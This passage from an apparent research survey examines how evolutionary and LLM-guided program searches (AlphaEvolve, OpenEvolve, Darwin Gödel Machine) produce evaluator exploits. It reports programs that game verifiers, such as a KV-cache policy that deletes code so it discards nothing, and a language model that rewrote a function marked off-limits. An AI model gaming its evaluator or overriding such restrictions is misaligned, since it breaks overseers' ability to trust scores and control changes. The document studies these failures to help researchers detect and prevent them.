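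Before the repair, the searches found exploits on 8 of the 54 problems. After it, they found exploits on 2, 3 and 4 problems in three repeats of the repair. The largest score increase from an exploit fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, which is still more than half its original size.

Shihab and Afrin then replaced the archive with other sets of exploits. Training on random edits, every edit in the grid, or only the strongest edits left exploits on 2 of 54 problems in each case. Each of these sets yielded 13 training examples, compared with 20 from the archive. Training only on ordinary solutions left exploits on all 8 affected problems. The differences between 2 and 4 problems are too small to rank the methods, but there is no sign that the archive's variety helped. Shihab and Afrin attribute the repair to training on exploits and claim only that the archive makes the audit easier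 to inspect.

Variety had little chance to matter in this experiment because all 20 archived exploits used the same mechanism, padding. The researchers also could not test whether the repair carried over to a kind of edit missing from the training examples, because reserving padding for that test left no exploits for training. A fair test of variety would need a grader with several common faults.

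The repair made the grader better at ranking correct solutions above corrupted ones, but its scores became less accurate as estimates of correctness because it raised them for both. Changing the formula for combining step scores had been more direct. On the grade-school problems, scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step had already removed nearly all the exploits without retraining, so knowing how the exploits worked was more useful there than having many examples of them.

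### When an exploit does not come back

After patching a fault, a team will naturally search again to check that the exploit is gone. Fuchs and colleagues warn that an exploit's absence from the second search does not prove that the repair worked. Two of their searches against the same, unchanged goalie each missed a strategy that the other found.

Three attack runs by Rajan give an idea of how often a search can miss an unrepaired fault. With the same model and instructions, the runs found exploitable tests in 28, 29 and 28 of 49 coding tasks, and in 35 tasks combined. Each run missed about a fifth of the tasks known to be exploitable, although nobody had repaired anything. If each search had a 20 percent chance of missing an unrepaired fault, three independent searches would all miss it 0.8 percent of the time. For a rarer fault that each search has a 50 percent chance of finding, three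 searches would all miss it 12.5 percent of the time, and five would all miss it about 3 percent of the time.

Replaying the old exploit is not a reliable test of a repair either. The hockey players that Fuchs and colleagues trained had adapted to the goalie's exact behavior. A small change to the goalie can make their shots miss while leaving the weakness open to a player who adjusts. Testers therefore have to copy the strategy by hand and see whether it still works. For a simulated robot, the team could start a short search from the old exploit and let the exploit adapt to the patched simulator. This tests the repair, while a search from fresh starts looks for other faults.

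The result also depends on which model is searching. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22.4 percent of Rajan's coding tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 57.8 percent. Zeng and colleagues used a weaker model for the repairs and stronger ones for the final attacks. Across their three sets of tasks, Claude Opus 5 exploited 295 tasks without hints before the repairs, and afterward it still exploited 94 of those in at least one of three attempts. So when the optimizer that helped with the repairs finds no more exploits, that is weak evidence that a stronger one will find none in the same evaluator.

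## What happens when an archive containing exploits is put to use

A team testing an evaluator wants exploits in its archive, but diversity pressure may be a hazard for a team that wants a working robot or program, not exploits, from the same search.

The argument for a hazard is that an archive keeps weak exploits, which a search for the single best score would drop, and breeds new solutions from them. When the search ends, the user receives hundreds or thousands of solutions instead of one and has to find the exploits among them.

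An archive can still hold legitimate solutions in the niches that an exploit has not filled, whereas a single-objective search that settles on an exploit leaves the user with one useless solution.

### One exploit against thirty

Suppose a single-objective run ends in an exploit. A quality-diversity search on the same task fills 100 cells, 30 with exploits and 70 with legitimate solutions, and every exploit outscores every legitimate solution. Whether the user gets an exploit from this archive depends on how they choose a solution.

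| How the user chooses | Single run | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the top scorer | an exploit | an exploit |
| Draws one solution at random | an exploit | an exploit 30 percent of the time |
| Draws ten solutions at random | only one to draw | at least one exploit 98 percent of the time |
| Checks solutions from the top score down | nothing left after 1 check | first honest solution at check 31 |
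| Checks solutions in random order | nothing left after 1 check | first honest solution after 1.4 checks on average |

The archive makes no difference to a user who takes the highest-scoring solution. It helps a user who draws one solution at random, although a random legitimate solution will usually be worse than the best legitimate one. A user who needs many solutions, such as a set of gaits for a robot, will almost certainly receive some exploits.

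The table favors the archive because it assumes that the single run found an exploit. Suppose instead that 20 percent of single runs end in an exploit, and that 60 percent of archives contain exploits in 30 of their 100 cells. Taking the top scorer from an archive then yields an exploit 60 percent of the time, three times the rate for a single run. Drawing a cell at random yields one 18 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.3), slightly less than a single run. With these numbers, whether the archive is riskier than a single run depends only on how the user chooses from it.

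Real checks also miss some exploits. Suppose a check misses each exploit 10 percent of the time. A user who works down the archive from the top score has to reject 30 exploits in a row, and will accept one 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰), compared with 10 percent for a single exploit. If the user checks solutions in random order, the first to pass is an exploit only about 4 percent of the time. These figures assume that the check errs independently on each exploit. If all 30 share a mechanism that the user either recognizes or doesn't, working from the top is no riskier than checking a single run. The risk is greatest when the archive holds many different exploits, the check is fallible and the user tries the best score first.

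### Program search with language models

In program search, the language model keeps editing stored programs, so an exploit among them can affect the whole run. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system, to 67 mathematical problems. The system sometimes exploited loopholes in the problem setup. Some verifiers, for instance, tested a condition only at sample points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never fall below zero between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function 1 − 3 sin²(10πx) passes because it equals 1 at every tested point, even though it falls to −2 halfway between them.

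In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each program is a search method that starts from the best mathematical object found so far and is scored by how much it improves that object. If that object used a loophole, every later program would start from it, however varied the programs were. Georgiev and colleagues do not report such a case, but sharing one starting object could undo the protection that a varied population gives.

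*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) follows 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. One described a program that created its own kind of list and redefined its length, so checks that relied on the length no longer worked. Another said that when a run seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. A language model reviewed each setup beforehand and caught many common loopholes, but exploits still appeared regularly.

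The mathematicians dealt with this by running a short trial, inspecting its output and starting again with a revised setup. They used the early population to test the evaluator and took results only from a later one. They mostly looked at the constructed objects, pictures of them and the score chart, because the programs could exceed 1,000 lines. Some let a run continue past a promising result to see whether simpler solutions would emerge on other branches.

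An exploit in an archive can also influence programs that do not descend from it. In the three systems that Oved and colleagues compared, the prompt for each edit contains the program to be changed and part of the archive. If a prompt shows five random programs from an archive in which 30 percent are exploits, at least one of the five is an exploit 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), and the language model may copy that exploit into a program that had none.

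Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, warn that if one exploit dominates the choice of parents, the rest of the search becomes effectively meaningless. In their system, Vesper, a second agent reads the code of each program that passes evaluation and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. This targets the breeding step directly, but the reviewer has to be right many times. In the worst scheduling run that Oved and colleagues examined, the top 69 programs all used the same exploit. A reviewer that missed a tenth of them would leave about seven eligible as parents.

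### An honest program that the search lost

A language model stores numbers for every token of its prompt in the KV cache. For long prompts, the cache can take up more memory than the model. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved programs that decide which tokens to keep. They scored each program by the model's accuracy on long-prompt tests after the program had discarded most of the cache.

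They used OpenEvolve, an open-source system in the style of AlphaEvolve, which applies diversity pressure in two ways. It divides the programs among separate populations, called islands, that occasionally exchange their best programs. Each island also has a MAP-Elites grid that sorts programs by length and by how much their code differs from other code.

In two of four runs, the winning program scored 95.6, almost matching the 95.7 that the model achieves with its whole cache, because the program discarded nothing. An honest program ranks the tokens and returns only the top ones, but the language model editing the programs had deleted the few characters that cut the list short, and the evaluator did not count the returned tokens. After Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, against about 85 for the project's best honest program.

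A longer run that found the same exploit bears directly on the claim that archives protect honest solutions. At iteration 1,073, the run produced an honest program that scored 90.7, within about half a point of the project's best under the same conditions. At iteration 1,264, a program that returned every token took first place with a score of 95.6. The search did not retain the honest program, so Poudel and colleagues had to go back to the earlier stage to report it as the run's result.

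They do not explain how the grids lost it. One plausible reason is that neither dimension separates exploits from honest programs. Deleting a few characters hardly changes a program's length or code, so the exploiting copy lands in or near the original's cell and outscores it. An archive can preserve honest solutions only if its descriptor puts them in different niches from the exploits.

The settings of six runs weakly suggest a link between diversity and exploits. In the table, temperature controls how varied the language model's edits are.

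| Islands | Population | Temperature | Iterations | Exploit reported as the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 0.7 | 500 | no |
| 9 | 400 | 0.7 | 500 | no |
| 9 | 400 | 1.0 | 500 | yes |
| 9 | 400 | 1.2 | 500 | no |
| 12 | 600 | 0.9 | 500 | yes |
| 12 | 600 | not stated | 1,500 | yes |

Both runs with 12 islands ended in an exploit, as did one of the three with 9 islands, but the run with 3 islands did not. The effect of island count is hard to isolate, because each configuration was run only once, several settings changed at once, and the longest run had three times as many chances to find an exploit. Extra variety also doesn't necessarily lead to better honest programs, since none of the first five runs found the combination of signals used by the project's best program.

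### Choosing the best of forty runs

People who use program search often launch several runs and keep the highest-scoring program. On the transaction-scheduling task described earlier, two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs in *Evolution or Illusion?* produced a program that scheduled 3 of 300 transactions. A user who picked one of these runs at random would have a 5 percent chance of getting that exploit. The best of three runs would be an exploit 15 percent of the time, the best of ten 44 percent, and the best of 20 about 76 percent.

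The expected best score therefore rises from 4,766 with one run to 21,277 with all 40, almost entirely because of the exploit. The same group sees this as a reason to run many seeds, since a small experiment would probably have missed the flaw in the benchmark. That reasoning holds if someone inspects the winner, but if the winner is deployed unchecked, each extra run makes it more likely to be an exploit.

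Less extreme exploits may be harder to notice. OpenEvolve's best program on the same task completed two workloads and dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in the third. It scored only about 13 percent higher than the best program that completed all three, a margin that could be mistaken for a real improvement.

Rerunning the winner does not always expose an exploit either. Oved and colleagues describe a task in which a program plans how to copy data across a cloud network at low cost. The simulator took its prices from network data that the program submitted, so a program could understate its bill. Rerunning such a program produced the same low bill, and the researchers detected the exploit only by comparing the submitted network with the real one. The best program from EvoX's 40 runs on that task used this exploit.

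### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the archived programs do the editing themselves. The system starts from one coding agent, a language model with software tools. In each iteration, it picks an agent from the archive, and that agent rewrites its own code to add a feature. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The language model inside the agents doesn't change.

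An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of its children. Suppose the system divides each score by one plus the number of children. An exploiting agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.1, while an honest agent that scores 0.3 and has no children gets 0.3. But each child of the exploiting agent starts with no children of its own and may inherit the exploit and its score, so the lineage can keep growing even as its founder is selected less often.

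After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on the benchmark SWE-bench, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. A version without the archive, which always modified the latest working agent, did worse on both. The archive mattered because the best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that scored below their parents, and a search that accepted only improvements would have dropped those two.

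An exploit of one benchmark should not help on another, so transfer tests give some evidence about whether these gains came from exploits. The best agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9 percent of the Polyglot problems, twice the first agent's rate. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent on SWE-bench, against 19.0 percent for the first agent with the same model. These results suggest that the best agent had learned to program better, but they do not show whether other agents in the archive scored well through exploits.

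Zhang and colleagues present the archive as a safety feature because it records which agent made each change and lets a team return to earlier versions. If a reviewer finds that one of 80 agents introduced an exploit and that 25 later agents descend from it, deleting those 26 leaves 54 from which the search can continue, whereas a search that keeps only its latest version may have no version without the exploit to return to. The evaluator still needs to be repaired, though, because a search that continued against it could find the same exploit again. In the cache study, separate runs made the same exploiting edit.

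### What a controlled test would need

None of these program-search experiments varies diversity pressure alone while keeping the evaluator fixed and counting exploits. Oved and colleagues used the same model and evaluator for every system, but the systems differed in more than their diversity rules. Poudel and colleagues changed several settings at once and repaired their evaluator during the project. Zhang and colleagues removed the archive to measure its effect on performance. *Hyperagents* (2026), which covers a successor to their system, makes a similar comparison to isolate the role of population-based search.

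The two tests described earlier, on the hockey game and the grader of reasoning, compared diversity pressure with single-objective search on a fixed evaluator. Both used search as a test, and the right experiment for program search would run one system with and without its islands and grid, using the same number of tokens, and then rerun the winners to look for exploits.

Where exploits are rare, it would take many runs to detect an effect of diversity pressure. On the scheduling task, 2.5 percent of runs ended in an exploit. If diversity pressure doubled that rate, researchers would need about 900 runs with it and 900 without it for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. At the average of about 4.9 million tokens per run that Oved and colleagues report, each set of 900 runs would use about 4.4 billion tokens. With an evaluator as loose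 as the first cache evaluator, about 55 runs in each set could distinguish a rate of 25 percent from one of 50 percent.

### A searched reward and an exploit it had never met

An archive can contain only exploits that were possible during the search. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested what happens when a new exploit becomes available later, although the search in that experiment kept no archive. Metoyer searched for an extra reward to help agents learn small key-and-door puzzles. Each candidate reward gave the agent four "needs", which it could satisfy by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something or opening and closing things. Metoyer selected one reward with CMA-ES, an algorithm that searches for a single best score, and one from an equal number of random candidates.

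The final comparison included agents trained on the task reward alone and agents trained with a small bonus for novelty. The table gives the average success rate over training, from 0 to 1, for 20 runs of each kind of agent. The searches had used the first two puzzles but not the third.

| Reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Task and novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
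| Task and random-search reward | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Task and CMA-ES reward | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |

The novelty bonus helped on DoorKey but scored far below both searched rewards on every puzzle. A hand-designed reward from an earlier study scored higher still on KeyCorridor, at 0.768. On that puzzle it counted picking up only the key and opening only the locked door, and its need to open the door grew back over time. Metoyer did not test which of these differences mattered.

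Metoyer then retrained agents with the CMA-ES reward on DoorKey and gave them a new action that set all four needs to zero. Agents get reward for any fall in the total drive, which is the weighted sum of the squared needs. Every need starts at 0.5 and the four weights add up to about 2.56, so an agent that uses the new action immediately gets 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64, the highest reward possible in an episode.

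With the reset action, the average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than agents had reached with no extra reward. Their extra reward per episode rose only from 0.592 to 0.637. Late in training, they took the reset action on 7.9 percent of steps, less than the 14.3 percent expected from choosing at random among the seven actions. The free payoff seems to have disrupted learning more than it produced agents dedicated to exploiting it, and Metoyer treats the drop in success as the main evidence.

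Metoyer ran this test only on the CMA-ES reward, so it doesn't show whether novelty-seeking agents are safer. A bonus for unfamiliar views ignores the four needs and would probably give no reward for a reset, but it has other weaknesses, such as the random screen. The test does show that selection doesn't protect against a flaw that was absent during the search. Metoyer advises including any exploits one can anticipate.

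An archive of different rewards might have supplied a better fallback if the rewards gave different amounts for a reset. By the same calculation, the random-search reward would give about 0.18 instead of 0.64. Nobody has tested whether that would be small enough to avoid the collapse.

### The safety argument about open-ended search

In 2020, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman gave a general form of the hazard argument. They wrote that open-ended search, which keeps producing new things without a fixed end point, is difficult to control because it invents things nobody foresaw, which is also why people value it. In 2025, Sheth and colleagues argued that open-ended AI systems are hard to predict and keep aligned with human intentions because they keep changing and build on their own output. Zhang and colleagues share part of this concern, writing that a self-improving system could amplify unwanted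 behavior over successive generations if its benchmark fails to measure safety, and that its code could become too complex for people to oversee.

One objection is that unexpected exploits also occur outside open-ended search. Sims and Krcah were looking for high scores when their creatures learned to fall over. Removing diversity pressure would not eliminate such exploits, and in the cache study the direct cause of the exploit was an evaluator that never counted the tokens.

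Another argument for archives is that they leave better records than searches that keep one solution. This helps only if people can read the changes, and Sheth and colleagues doubt that they can when systems keep modifying themselves. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve already judged programs mainly by their output because the code was too long.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest adding safety to the criteria by which the system judges its agents. That could steer the search toward safer designs, but the safety measure would be part of the evaluator and could also have flaws. In their current system, agents cannot change the rules for storing agents and choosing parents, which limits what an exploit can affect as long as the software enforces that restriction. In the cache study, comments in the code marked the token-selection function as off-limits, but OpenEvolve did not enforce this,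 and the language model rewrote the function.

The argument is most convincing for a long search that builds on its own output while its evaluator stays the same. An early exploit then has many generations to spread, and later programs may depend on it. The argument is weaker for a short search whose results a person checks before using them.

### Archives that people inspect, deploy or train on

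Testers who search a hockey game for easy ways to score want to find exploits, and an extra one takes them some time to review. Diversity pressure is attractive here even if it produces more exploits than single-objective search, as long as they don't all use the same mechanism.

Inspection can also make a search for genuine results fairly safe. Georgiev and colleagues passed some of AlphaEvolve's constructions to one AI system that derived a proof and to another that rewrote the proof for a computer to check. When a proof was too hard for the second system, they checked it by hand. A flaw in the verifier that scored the search could still waste a run, but these checks would catch a false result because they don't share that flaw.

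Deployment removes that safeguard unless the user adds another. The six-legged robot described earlier tried each gait from its map before adopting it, so a bad entry wasted a trial or two. A company that deployed the exploiting cache program without such a test would have seen excellent accuracy and no saving in memory. Monitoring accuracy, the measure used in the search, would not have revealed the fault.

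Training a neural network on an archive is harder to reverse, because deleting an exploit from the archive afterward does not remove its influence from the network's weights. With the 30-exploit archive, 30 percent of the training examples are exploits when all cells count equally. If exploits score 15, honest solutions score 10 and examples count in proportion to their scores, the share rises to 39 percent (450 of 1,150 points). Go-Explore's developers discarded the treasure-room sequences before they trained a network on the rest, when removing them was easier.

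The search draws its parents from the archive throughout the run, so the archive is in use even if people plan to inspect it only at the end. The long cache run lasted about three weeks, and its exploit reached first place at iteration 1,264 of 1,500, so the search ran with an invalid program in the lead for roughly the last three days. Had the exploit appeared at iteration 100, it would have led for most of the run. A team can limit the lost time by checking the leading programs every day or two and, after a repair, restarting from an earlier copy of the archive.
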